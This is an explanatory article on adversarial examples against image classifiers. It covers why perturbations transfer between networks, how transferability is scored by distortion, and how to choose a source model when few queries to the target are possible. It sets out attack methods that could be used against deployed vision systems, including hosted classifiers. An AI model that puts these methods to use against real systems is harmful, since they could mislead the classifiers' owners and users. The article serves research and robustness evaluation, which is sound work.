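# Why adversarial examples transfer between models, and how to choose a source model with few queries to the target

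## Adversarial examples, source models and target models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, by a small amount, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. For example, a network that correctly labels a picture of a panda may label it a gibbon after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers have studied this effect in neural networks since 2013, and from the start they noticed that a picture altered to fool one network often fools another, even one with a different design and different training pictures. This is called transfer. It matters for security because the owner of a deployed classifier usually keeps its internals private, while many comparable networks are free to download. An attacker can alter a picture to fool one of those networks and hope that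 it also fools the deployed classifier. The network that the attacker holds is the source model (many papers say "surrogate"), and the network that the attacker wants to fool is the target model.

### Classifiers and the size of a perturbation

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image and returns a label. The image is a list of numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel if it is in colour. A neural network computes a probability for every possible label and returns the most probable one. The usual test bed is a version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 1,000 possible labels. An image $x$ with correct label $y$ can be altered by adding a perturbation $r$, a list of changes to its pixel values. The result, $x + r$, is an adversarial example if $f(x) = y$ but $f(x + r) \neq y$, provided that $r$ is small enough to leave the correct label unchanged. In *Most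 Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), this last condition is that the two images should look identical to the human eye. Experiments instead use a numerical measure of the size of $r$, and two such measures are common.

One is the Euclidean length of the perturbation: square every change, add up the squares and take the root. Since a large image has more values to change than a small one, Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, divide the length by the square root of the number $N$ of pixel values. The result is the distortion,

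$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\lVert r \rVert_2}{\sqrt{N}},$$

which is roughly the typical change per pixel value. The other measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, also known as the max norm.

In an image with four pixel values, a perturbation that changes each value by 2 has length $\sqrt{4+4+4+4} = 4$, distortion $4/\sqrt{4} = 2$ and largest change 2. A perturbation that changes only one value, by 4, also has length 4 and distortion 2, but its largest change is 4. The two are the same size by the Euclidean measure, but the second is twice as large in the max norm. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, changing every value by 2 gives a length of about 776, but the distortion is still 2.

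An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label. This distinction matters a lot for transfer, because two networks can give the same picture different wrong labels.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's parameters and can therefore compute the gradient, which nearly all strong attacks depend on. The loss function used in training measures how badly the network does on an image, and is high when the correct label gets a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that value changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient.

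An attacker without the target's parameters may still be able to query it by submitting an image and reading the output. In *SoK*, a review of 164 attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sort these settings by what the target returns: a confidence score for every label, scores for the top few labels, or just the predicted label. Maho and colleagues assume the last setting, which is the hardest for the attacker, and say that a good label-only attack takes thousands of queries.

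In a transfer attack, the attacker instead crafts the perturbation on a source model, with full use of that model's gradients, and then applies it to the target. The attacker makes no queries to the target, or only a few to adjust the perturbation's length.

The terminology is not settled. Suya and colleagues count transfer attacks as black-box attacks. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reserves "black-box" for transfer attacks and calls query attacks "gray-box". Maho and colleagues contrast a "black box attack" with a transfer attack, so they must mean an attack that uses the target's outputs and no source model.

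### Attacks on a single model

The simplest gradient attack takes one step. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) computed the gradient once and moved every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$, upwards where the gradient was positive and downwards where it was negative. They explained that such a small step can have a large effect because the changes to individual pixels add up. If a network's response to an image were a weighted sum of its $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$, the step would shift the sum by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with $n$, while the largest change to any pixel stays at $\epsilon$. The panda that was classified as a gibbon comes from this paper, and the step used there was no larger than the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record.

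One step tends to understate how vulnerable a network is, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Madry and colleagues proposed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes many smaller ones. The attacker fixes a perturbation budget in advance, usually a limit $\epsilon$ on the largest change, and often starts from a random point inside it. Each round computes the gradient at the current image, moves every pixel value by a step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, and pulls back any value that has left the budget:

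$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \text{loss}(x^t, y))\right),$$

where $\Pi_\epsilon$ stands for the pulling back. With $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$, a pixel value of 120 that rises at every step reaches 128 after four rounds and stays there. Madry and colleagues ran the procedure from 100,000 random starting points around an image and found that the final losses clustered closely, which suggested to them that PGD gets near the worst that any gradient method could do. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

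PGD searches within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, whereas DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2016) looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. It treats the network as linear around the current image, so that a flat surface separates the current label from each of the others. The distance to each surface is the gap between the two labels' scores divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. DeepFool moves the image to the nearest surface. Because the real boundary is curved, this may not change the label, so DeepFool repeats the process from the new point until the label changes. It almost always finds an adversarial example, so the quality of a run depends on how small the distortion is, not on the success rate.

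A label-only attack has no gradient to follow, and a small change to the image usually leaves the label unchanged. The attacker therefore starts with an image that the target already mislabels, such as the original with heavy noise added. A binary search along the line between this image and the original finds a point on the decision boundary, where the label changes. The attacker then looks for a boundary point closer to the original. GeoDA (Rahmati and colleagues, 2020) submits many slightly shifted copies of the boundary point, uses the labels to estimate which direction is perpendicular to the boundary, and searches from the original along that direction. SurFree (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2021) skips this estimate. It picks a random direction and tests points on an arc where a closer boundary point should lie if the boundary is nearly flat, then keeps any improvement and repeats with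 a new direction. RayS (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches only among perturbations that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount. It reverses the sign of the perturbation on whole blocks of pixels and keeps the changes that reduce the distance to the boundary.

### Overfitting to the source

Adversarial examples made by running PGD or DeepFool on a source model work poorly against the target, according to Maho and colleagues, because the perturbation is too specific to the source. This resembles overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it fails on new data. Here the source corresponds to the training data and the target to the new data. An attack that follows one network's gradients for many steps will exploit whatever lowers that network's accuracy, including irregularities that no other network shares.

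Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found an example of this in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, where they plotted the labels that five networks gave to images on a plane around one photograph of an anemone fish. VGG-16, an early convolutional network, had a small hole inside the region it labelled correctly. An image in that hole fools VGG-16 at very low distortion but does not transfer, because the other four networks had no such hole. Researchers still disagree somewhat about how general the problem is. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which many-step attacks transfer worse than one-step attacks, and other work in which better-guided gradients remove this disadvantage.

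Methods designed for transfer try to keep the attack from relying on such irregularities. Maho and colleagues use three of them, which vary or average different things:

- DI, for "diverse inputs" (Xie and colleagues, 2019), varies the image. Before each gradient computation it resizes the picture at random and pads the edges, with some probability $p$, so that the perturbation has to work on many versions of the picture. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, report that a higher $p$ improves transfer and costs a much milder loss of success on the source itself.
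- TAIG (Huang and Kong, 2022) replaces the gradient with integrated gradients. An ordinary gradient gives the slope at one point, where it may reflect a local quirk. Integrated gradients average the slopes along a path from a reference image, such as a black one, to the picture under attack, and weight each pixel by how far it moved along the path.
- DWP, or diversified weight pruning (Wang, Wu and Chen, 2022), varies the network. It removes random selections of the source's less important weights, which yields a family of slightly different networks of similar accuracy, and crafts the perturbation against them together. Its inventors had targeted attacks in mind.

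### The first transfer results

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported both adversarial examples in neural networks and their transfer between models. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained three small networks. Networks A and B had different designs and learned from the same half, while network C had A's design and learned from the other half. They looked for the smallest perturbations that fooled one network completely and tried them on the others. They then lengthened each perturbation without changing its direction. In the table, distortions are measured with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and percentages are error rates.

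| Perturbation | Distortion | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted on A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Crafted on B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Crafted on A, lengthened | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Crafted on B, lengthened | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original length, the perturbations barely transferred to network C. The lengthened ones transferred far better, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The original perturbations therefore already pointed in a direction that harmed the other networks, but they were too short. The table also shows that transfer need not be symmetric, since A's minimal perturbations fooled B four times as often as B's fooled A. Most of that gap disappears at the larger distortion, which is early evidence that a success rate means little without the size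 of the perturbation.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights and behave in a largely linear way, so a direction that raises the loss of one should raise the loss of another. To test this, they crafted adversarial examples on a deep network and gave them to two shallow models, one linear and one strongly non-linear. When the deep network and the shallow model were both wrong, the linear model chose the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the non-linear model did so 54.3% of the time. They acknowledged that their explanation does not account for some of the shared mistakes.

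Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, turned transfer into a practical attack and extended it beyond neural networks. In their tests on handwritten digits, a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the examples crafted on logistic regression, a simple linear model. They also trained a source model from the answers to 800 queries and used it to make classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google err on 96.19% and 88.94% of inputs. These percentages are attack success rates, the share of inputs on which the target errs. The rates are high, but the digit experiments allowed changes of a quarter or more of the full pixel range, which would be clearly visible in a photograph.

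Liu and colleagues tested transfer on ImageNet, with 100 photographs and the five networks already mentioned. Perturbations with a distortion below 2 (on the 0 to 255 scale) fooled the network they came from but did not transfer well. The team therefore raised the distortion to about 23, and untargeted examples from a single source then fooled the other networks in 61% to 95% of cases. Targeted examples from a single source made a second network give the chosen label in at most 4% of cases, and this figure rose sharply only when the team attacked several source models at once. The gradients of the five networks were also nearly perpendicular to one another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the networks have all learned similar weights.

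This early work raises the questions of why a direction computed from one network's gradients should mislead another network when their gradients have so little in common, and which source to use. In Liu and colleagues' tests, examples from VGG-16 fooled the other networks in 78% to 95% of cases and examples from GoogLeNet in 61% to 81%, at nearly the same distortion. An attacker who cannot inspect the target has no obvious way to know beforehand which source will transfer better. Maho and colleagues studied the choice of source with 48 networks, and to compare sources fairly they first needed a transferability score that accounts for distortion.

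## Measuring transfer by the size of the perturbation

Maho and colleagues begin their case against the attack success rate with a thought experiment about two models, a robust one that only a large perturbation fools and a weak one that a small perturbation fools. Adversarial examples crafted on the robust model will nearly always fool the weak one, because their perturbations are large enough to fool almost any weaker model. Examples crafted on the weak model have small perturbations and fool the robust model less often. Judged by success rate, the robust model looks like an excellent source and the weak model like a poor one, but this ranking could come entirely from the size of the perturbations, which the attacker can change at will. The attacker needs a source that provides a good adversarial direction, and the success rate alone does not measure that.

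With a fixed perturbation budget, such as a change of at most 16 to each pixel value, no source model benefits from being allowed larger perturbations than the others. But a success counts the same whether a change of 2 would have fooled the target or it took a change of 15. When the budget is large and the target is weak, good and mediocre directions both succeed, so the success rate doesn't distinguish between them.

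### The smallest distortion along a direction

Maho and colleagues therefore separate the direction of a perturbation from its length. The attack on source $s$ supplies a direction $u$ for image $x$, scaled so that its distortion is exactly 1. They then ask how far the image has to move along $u$ before the target $t$ changes its label:

$$d_{s,t}(x) = \min\{\delta > 0 : f_t(x + \delta u) \neq y\}.$$

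The attacker can estimate this number with a line search on the target. Suppose the target labels the original correctly and mislabels it at distortion 128. The attacker tries 64, then 32 if the target mislabels that image or 96 if it doesn't, and after eight queries has located a point where the label changes to within 0.5. The label may change back and forth along the line, so this search can miss the first change. The definition assumes an attacker who always finds the first change, and Maho and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it a best-case measure of transfer.

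Separating a perturbation's direction from its length only makes sense if the direction does not depend much on the length the attacker chose. DI, TAIG and DWP all take a perturbation budget as a setting, so Maho and colleagues ran each with budgets of 4, 8 and 16. When they measured success by distortion, the results were nearly the same for all three budgets. For these attacks, at least, a larger budget mostly gives a longer perturbation in a similar direction.

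Once we know the minimum distortion for each image, we can plot the attack's success rate against distortion. This curve, the operating characteristic $P(D)$, gives the share of images that the attack can turn into adversarial examples with a distortion below $D$. It rises from 0 towards 1, and a better attack has a curve that rises at smaller distortions. Against CoatLite-small, a network that combines convolution with attention, a white-box attack reached a success rate of 50% at a distortion of 0.19, while a black-box attack needed 9.7.

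### The transferability score

The two curves just mentioned serve as reference points. For each image, Maho and colleagues ran four white-box attacks on the target and kept the smallest distortion, then did the same with three black-box attacks (SurFree, RayS and GeoDA) at 2,000 queries each. They used several attacks of each kind because a single one may happen to suit some models better than others. The transferability score places the transfer attack's curve between the two reference curves:

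$$T_{s,t} = \frac{\int_0^\infty \left(P_{s,t}(D) - P_{\mathrm{bb}}(D)\right)\,dD}{\int_0^\infty \left(P_{\mathrm{wb}}(D) - P_{\mathrm{bb}}(D)\right)\,dD},$$

where "wb" stands for white-box and "bb" for black-box. The numerator is the area between the transfer curve and the black-box curve, counted as negative wherever the transfer curve is lower. The denominator is the area between the two reference curves. If the transfer attack does as well as the white-box attack, $T$ is 1. If it only matches the black-box attack, $T$ is 0, and if it needs more distortion than that, $T$ is negative.

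The integrals reduce to something simpler. Take $n$ images, and consider one that needs a distortion of $d$. It counts as a failure at every $D$ up to $d$ and as a success afterwards, so it adds a strip of width $d$ and height $1/n$ to the area above the curve. Adding up the strips for all the images gives the mean distortion. The area between two curves is therefore the difference between two means, and

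$$T_{s,t} = \frac{\bar d_{\mathrm{bb}} - \bar d_{s,t}}{\bar d_{\mathrm{bb}} - \bar d_{\mathrm{wb}}}.$$

Maho and colleagues' version of this formula sorts the distortions before summing them. Sorting helps to draw the curve but does not change the sums.

Suppose the white-box attack has a mean distortion of 0.2 and the black-box attack has a distortion of 10 on every image. A transfer attack with a mean distortion of 6 then scores $(10-6)/(10-0.2) \approx 0.41$. With a mean of 12, it scores $(10-12)/9.8 \approx -0.20$.

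The denominator lets us compare targets that differ in robustness. If a more robust target has a white-box mean of 3 and a black-box mean of 13, a transfer attack that needs 9 on every image scores $(13-9)/(13-3) = 0.4$, almost the same as the attack that needed 6 on the weaker target. With a distortion limit of 7, the success rate would be 100% on the weaker target (assuming that every image there needs exactly 6) and 0% on the more robust one, although the two directions are about equally useful relative to the gap between each target's white-box and black-box means.

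Because $T$ is relative, it also depends on the quality of the reference attacks. If a new black-box attack needs a perturbation of only 7 where the old one needed 10, the score of a transfer attack with a mean of 6 drops from 0.41 to about 0.15, even though the transfer attack is unchanged. Values of $T$ from two studies are comparable only if both used reference attacks of similar strength. The score also leaves out the number of queries. Three black-box attacks with 2,000 queries each use 6,000 queries per image, whereas a transfer attack needs only the handful for the line search. An attacker who is short of queries might accept a score of 0, which means the same average distortion as the black-box reference, with far fewer queries.

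### A few images can decide the score

$T$ is sensitive to extreme values because it uses means. With the same reference values as before, suppose nine out of ten images need a distortion of 5 and one needs 90. The transfer attack beats the black-box attack on nine of the images, but its mean distortion is 13.5 and its score is about $-0.36$, which is worse than that of an attack that loses to the black-box attack on every image.

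| Distortion needed on ten images | Mean | Images on which transfer beats black-box | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on all ten | 6 | 10 | 0.41 |
| 12 on all ten | 12 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 5 on nine, 90 on one | 13.5 | 9 | −0.36 |
| 5 on nine, 10 on one | 5.5 | 9 | 0.46 |

The scale itself creates this imbalance. Even a white-box attack needs a perturbation of about 0.2, so on any one image the transfer attack's perturbation can be at most about 9.8 smaller than the black-box attack's, but it can be larger by much more than that. In the example, the score becomes negative if the tenth image needs a perturbation of more than 55.

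Maho and colleagues report such values. For a photograph of a tram, the best source needed a distortion of 6.94, a randomly chosen source 33.3 and the worst source 128.7. For a photograph of a computer mouse, the worst source needed 87.8. The distortions from the worst sources ruined both pictures, and the target labelled them as jigsaw puzzles.

A negative $T$ therefore means that the transfer attack's average distortion is higher than the black-box attack's, but the transfer attack may still need less distortion on most images. This caveat applies to the main experimental result of Maho and colleagues, that a randomly chosen source has a negative average score. The operating characteristic is more informative here. In the example, it would show a success rate of 90% for the transfer attack and 0% for the black-box attack at any distortion between 5 and 10.

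Giving the bad images this much weight has some justification, because an attack that ruins one picture in ten has a real defect that a median would hide completely. But distortions of 90 and 130 are equally useless to an attacker, and $T$ treats the second as much worse. A sensible attacker would also notice during the line search that the direction was not working and switch to a black-box attack for that image. In the last row of the table, which shows this case, the tenth image has a distortion of 10 instead of 90, and the score rises to 0.46. The switch takes thousands of queries, but only for one image in ten. For an attacker with this option, capping each distortion at the black-box value would give a fairer measure than $T$ as defined.

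### Corrections that keep the success rate

Most researchers still report success rates at a fixed budget. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, follows what it describes as common practice: a budget of 16 (written 16/255 when pixel values run from 0 to 1), 1,000 images, and by default a single source, the convolutional network ResNet-50. Researchers can make several corrections within this format to address different faults.

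One fault is to count images that the target already mislabelled before the attack as successes. If a target mislabels 20% of unaltered images, an attack that does nothing then gets a success rate of about 20%. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only the images that the target classified correctly before the attack. This is fair to each target, but it means that different targets are tested on different images. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) instead used 5,000 images that all the target models classify correctly, and Maho and colleagues did the same with 100 images and 48 models. However, a common set probably favours easy images, since every model has to get them right.

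The fooling rate, which Gu and colleagues call the most popular measure of transfer, has yet another denominator, the number of adversarial examples that fooled the source. It is the share of those examples that also fooled the target. If an attack fools the source on 50 of 100 images and the target on 25 of those 50, the fooling rate is 50%, although only 25 of the 100 images fooled both models.

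Another fault is that a low success rate may reflect a tough target, as in the thought experiment. Liang and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2021, which Gu and colleagues describe: divide the change that the transfer attack causes in the target's output by the change that a white-box attack of the same size causes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, apply the same idea to success rates:

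$$\text{normalised success rate} = \frac{\text{success rate of the transfer attack on the target}}{\text{success rate of the white-box attack on the target}}.$$

Their results for PGD at a budget of 4 show the effect. Adversarial examples from a robust ResNet-50, one trained on adversarial examples, fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 5.6% of images. Examples from a robust vision transformer fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 7.4%. A white-box attack fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 100% of images and the robust one on only 32.2%. Dividing each transfer rate by the white-box rate for the same target gives normalised rates of 0.06 and 0.23, so the second source did about four times as well relative to the white-box attack.

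Normalisation works less well for comparing attacks, because a weak white-box attack makes the denominator small. With a robust ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) as the source and the robust ResNet-50 as the target, PGD succeeded on 6.8% of images and OPS, an attack designed for transfer, on 8.8%. As white-box attacks on the same target, PGD succeeded on 32.2% and OPS on 13.4%. Dividing each attack's transfer rate by its white-box rate gives 0.21 for PGD and 0.66 for OPS. OPS scores about three times as high mainly because it is poor at attacking the target directly. Maho and colleagues avoid this by using the same white-box reference, the best of four attacks, for every transfer attack on a given target.

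Wang and colleagues are most concerned about the budget, arguing that a perturbation of 16 may damage the picture so much that many models fail for reasons unrelated to any shared weakness. They therefore propose untargeted attacks at a budget of 4 as the main test. Their second test uses targeted attacks at 16, because general damage to the picture is unlikely to produce one particular wrong label. They used 500 images that every model in the comparison classified correctly. The table gives average success rates with a standard ResNet-50 as the source and three standard networks of other designs as the targets. All the attacks except PGD were designed for transfer.

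| Attack | Untargeted, budget 16 | Untargeted, budget 4 | Targeted, budget 16 | Targeted, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

The best attack's transfer rate falls from 71.9% to 14.3% when the budget shrinks to a quarter. All five attacks still succeeded on more than 96% of images on the source itself at the smaller budget, so the drop is mainly a loss of transfer. The ranking also changes, with BFA slightly ahead of AWT and MEF at a budget of 16 but behind both at 4. These differences are small, but they illustrate the risk of ranking attacks at a single budget. Each untargeted column in effect gives one point on a curve of transfer rate against max-norm perturbation size, and the points in between are missing.

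The targeted results are harder to interpret. At a budget of 16, AWT made even the source give the chosen label on only 13.6% of images, so its failure to transfer is weak evidence about the target. Targeted transfer also requires both networks to give the same wrong label, which is unnecessary if the attacker only wants the target to misclassify the image.

One result in the same experiments resembles the thought experiment. At a budget of 16, plain PGD on a robust Swin-B, a transformer network, fooled four standard networks on 78.5% of images on average, more than OPS did from the standard ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues regard this as a sign that the usual test overestimates transfer, which may be premature. Both sources had the same budget, so larger pixel changes do not explain the robust one's higher rate. Either its directions were better, or its perturbations erased parts of the picture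 that every network relies on. But erasing such parts while people can still recognise the picture also exploits a shared weakness. The 78.5% rate does not show how much distortion each image needed, which a line search would have measured.

### Success rate and distortion in medical images

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between the success rate of a transfer attack and the size of the perturbation, although we would expect one if success depended so strongly on size. They attacked classifiers on four sets of medical images: tissue samples, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. They tested 3,500 configurations, using seven networks, seven attacks and five budgets from 2 to 32. Across these, the correlation between success rate and the Euclidean length of the perturbation was 0.03, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a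 perfect one. As the budget rose from 2 to 32, the success rate stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for transfer between convolutional networks, and between 91.4% and 92.8% for transfer between transformers.

Curl and colleagues conclude that success rate and perturbation size measure different things, and that evaluations should report both. The recommendation is reasonable, but their experiment supports it only weakly. They used networks trained on ImageNet, without further training on medical images. They counted an attack as successful whenever a network mislabeled the altered image, but they do not report the networks' accuracy on unaltered images. A classifier that guesses at random among nine types of tissue is wrong 89% of the time, and one that guesses among five retinal grades is wrong 80% of the time. The reported success rates were 75% to 93% and hardly changed when the perturbation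 budget increased sixteenfold, so they could consist largely of errors that the networks would have made anyway. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, where every network classified the unaltered images correctly, the success rate depended heavily on the budget.

The study also does not test the main claim of Maho and colleagues. The budget largely fixed the length of the perturbation in advance in each configuration, so the correlation shows whether larger budgets go with higher success rates. It cannot show how little distortion each source's direction would have needed, because the study did not search for the minimum. The study did not test transfer between convolutional networks and transformers in either direction. In 980 of the 3,500 configurations, the source and the target were the same network, so more than a quarter of the data behind the correlation comes from white-box attacks.

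### Distortion and visibility

A more basic objection to $T$, and to any budget, is that distortion is only a distance between lists of numbers, while attackers want perturbations that people do not notice. Making a whole photograph slightly brighter can produce the same distortion as speckling a clear sky with coloured dots, but the dots are much easier to see. Researchers have proposed many alternative scores. One of them, LPIPS, agrees better with human vision than traditional measures do, according to *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision. LPIPS compares two images by the responses they cause inside a neural network, and a lower value means the images look more alike.

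*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the budget from 2 to 32 and plots each attack's success rate against eight measures of image quality, which makes it possible to check how far pixel distances and these measures diverge. The resulting curves are close to an operating characteristic, with visibility in place of distortion. At a budget of 16, PGD's changes appear much less visible than those of OPS (LPIPS of 0.155 against 0.293), but PGD succeeded on only 32% of images and OPS on 96% (averages over eight networks, including the source). At smaller budgets, the stronger attacks reached the same 32% and scored better than PGD on the reported measures. The apparent conflict between transferring well and staying hard to see came from comparing attacks at one fixed budget. This supports Maho and colleagues' decision to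 compare whole curves, whichever measure of size is used.

The same experiments show that the max norm is a poor measure of how visible a perturbation is. Dai and colleagues report distortion as PSNR, a logarithmic measure that can be converted back approximately. With the largest change fixed at 16, the typical distortion was about 9.5 for PGD and 12.5 for OPS. They also propose a modification that keeps fewer pixels at the limit. Applied to MI-FGSM, an attack that averages gradients over successive steps, it reduced the distortion from about 11.5 to 8.6 and LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198, while the success rate rose slightly. The largest change was still 16, so comparing max norms would not have shown the improvement.

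Two perturbations with equal distortion can differ in visibility, and perceptual scores can rank them in opposite orders. One of the modified attacks, a variant of MEF, had almost exactly the same distortion as PGD, about 9.5. Its LPIPS was worse (0.199 against 0.155), but its NIQE, a score for how natural an image looks without reference to the original, was better (6.65 against 8.29). Lower is better for both scores.

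Replacing distortion with LPIPS would also create a new problem, because LPIPS relies on a neural network that can itself be attacked. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) describes adversarial examples made against one version of LPIPS, and combines two attacks in a way meant to make the examples transfer better to other similarity measures. The most direct test is to ask people to tell original and altered images apart. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* notes that researchers do this only sometimes, and Dai and colleagues call it the natural next step for their own work.

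How much this matters for $T$ depends on how much the distortions differ. For one image and one direction, a longer perturbation is normally easier to see, so the line search is still sensible. Perturbations in different directions are harder to compare. If one source needs a distortion of 6 and another needs 7, the second perturbation may well be less visible, so a small difference in $T$ should not decide between the two sources. The gaps between the best and worst sources are often far larger. For the photograph of the computer mouse, the best source needed 5.62, a randomly chosen one 35.9 and the worst 87.8. Maho and colleagues describe perturbations of about 8 in their sample photographs as imperceptible and those from random sources as noisy. This is their own impression, not the result of a test with viewers, but no plausible measure of visibility would reverse a difference of that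 size.

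## How a randomly chosen source model compares with a black-box attack

Maho and colleagues took 47 networks from Timm, a public library of image classifiers, and added a ResNet-50 that had been trained on adversarial examples to make it robust. The 48 networks fall into 15 architecture families, most with three members, and include both convolutional networks and transformers. All of them use the same 1,000 ImageNet labels. The test set was 100 photographs that all 48 networks classify correctly.

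Every network served as both a source and a target, which makes 2,304 pairs for each of the three transfer methods, DI, TAIG and DWP. An attacker who knows nothing about the target cannot count on having a closely related model, so the main results exclude all sources from the target's own family, leaving about 45 candidates per target. The black-box reference was the best of the three label-only attacks already described. The white-box reference was the best of DeepFool, PGD, I-FGSM (essentially PGD without the random start) and BP, which moves along the decision boundary to shrink the perturbation.

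### Scores of random and best sources

An attacker who picks a source model for DI at random has almost a 50% chance of doing worse than the black-box attack against CoatLite-small. On this target, the white-box attack reaches a 50% success rate at a distortion of 0.19, and the black-box attack reaches it at 9.7. Over all targets the attacker's odds are worse, because most of the 2,304 scores for DI are negative.

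The table gives the average transferability scores, where 0 matches the black-box reference and 1 matches the white-box reference. The "best" source is chosen separately for each image as the one that needs the least distortion. The table also converts the scores into mean distortions for a hypothetical target with a white-box mean of 0.2 and a black-box mean of 10.

| Transfer method | Random source: score | Random source: mean distortion | Best source: score | Best source: mean distortion |
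|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | −0.16 | 11.6 | 0.52 | 4.9 |
| TAIG | −0.12 | 11.2 | 0.46 | 5.5 |
| DWP | −0.72 | 17.1 | 0.34 | 6.7 |

On this target, a randomly chosen source model needs 12% to 16% more distortion than the black-box attack with DI or TAIG, and about 70% more with DWP. The best source needs about half to two thirds as much distortion as the black-box attack, but more than 20 times as much as the white-box attack.

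The choice of source matters more than the choice of method. Maho and colleagues also took directions from ordinary white-box attacks on the source, which aren't designed for transfer. With the best source for each image, plain PGD scored 0.29, which is 0.23 below DI with its best source but 0.45 above DI with a random one. DeepFool scored only 0.03 even with the best source. It can still beat DI on images that need little distortion, but DI does much better on the difficult ones. An attacker who knew the best combination of source and method for each image, choosing from all seven methods, would score 0.65.

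### Sources, targets and images

Some networks are good or bad sources almost regardless of the target. In the matrix of DI scores, PiT-small-dist, a small transformer, transfers well to every target, and DPN68b, a convolutional network, is always a bad source. Among targets, the ResNet family is fairly easy to attack by transfer, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is the hardest, followed by small members of two transformer families. Because the score already adjusts for each target's robustness, this result means that other networks' directions work poorly on the robust ResNet-50 even compared with those a black-box attack finds.

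A network's effectiveness as a source is separate from its vulnerability as a target. Li, Domico and colleagues (2023), in *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, measured both for six networks, using PGD with a budget of 4. They gave each network one score that combines its success rates as a source and another that combines the other networks' success rates against it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels, a vision transformer scored 0.88 as a source and 0.30 as a target, while two ResNets averaged 0.59 as sources and 0.96 as targets. The transformer's adversarial examples therefore fooled the ResNets far more often than the ResNets' examples fooled the transformer.

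The best source also depends on the image. In Maho and colleagues' experiment, one source stands out for a typical target, but it is the best choice for only about 60% of the images, and this share falls as more candidates become available. An attacker who has to use one source for all images can get a positive score, but even the best source scores below 0.5. If the DI method needs a large distortion for a given image, source and target, the TAIG and DWP methods usually need one too.

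Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, examined differences between images on a much larger scale. They attacked 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven networks all classify correctly, and counted how many of the 42 possible transfers between two networks succeeded for each photograph. On average over three attacks, many photographs transferred between 10 and 20 times. But 585 transferred fewer than 5 times and 1,743 more than 25 times. Random noise or a change of contrast alone was enough to change the label of about half of the photographs on at least one network, and these photographs transferred far more easily than the rest.

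### Is the black-box baseline fair?

The finding that a random source is worse than a black-box attack comes from a comparison with very different numbers of queries. Each of the three black-box attacks used 2,000 queries per image, for a total of 600,000 over all 100 images, while a line search takes about eight per image, or 800 in total. A black-box attack also starts from a heavily distorted image and improves it gradually, so early in its run it presumably does worse than a random source. Maho and colleagues report that the black-box attacks converge within 2,000 queries, but they do not show when these attacks overtake an average source. Their result therefore applies to an attacker who can make thousands of queries per image. For an attacker limited to a few dozen, a random source may well be the better option.

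Which of these attackers is realistic depends on the system. Suya and colleagues point out that rate limits, fees and the risk of detection can all restrict queries, and that someone who sends malware to a victim may be unable to query the victim's detector. At the other extreme, an attacker may hold an encrypted copy of the target on their own hardware and query it as often as they like. An attacker who can't query the target can't run a black-box attack or the line search, and has to fix the perturbation's length in advance. Neither the baseline nor the transferability score describes this situation well.

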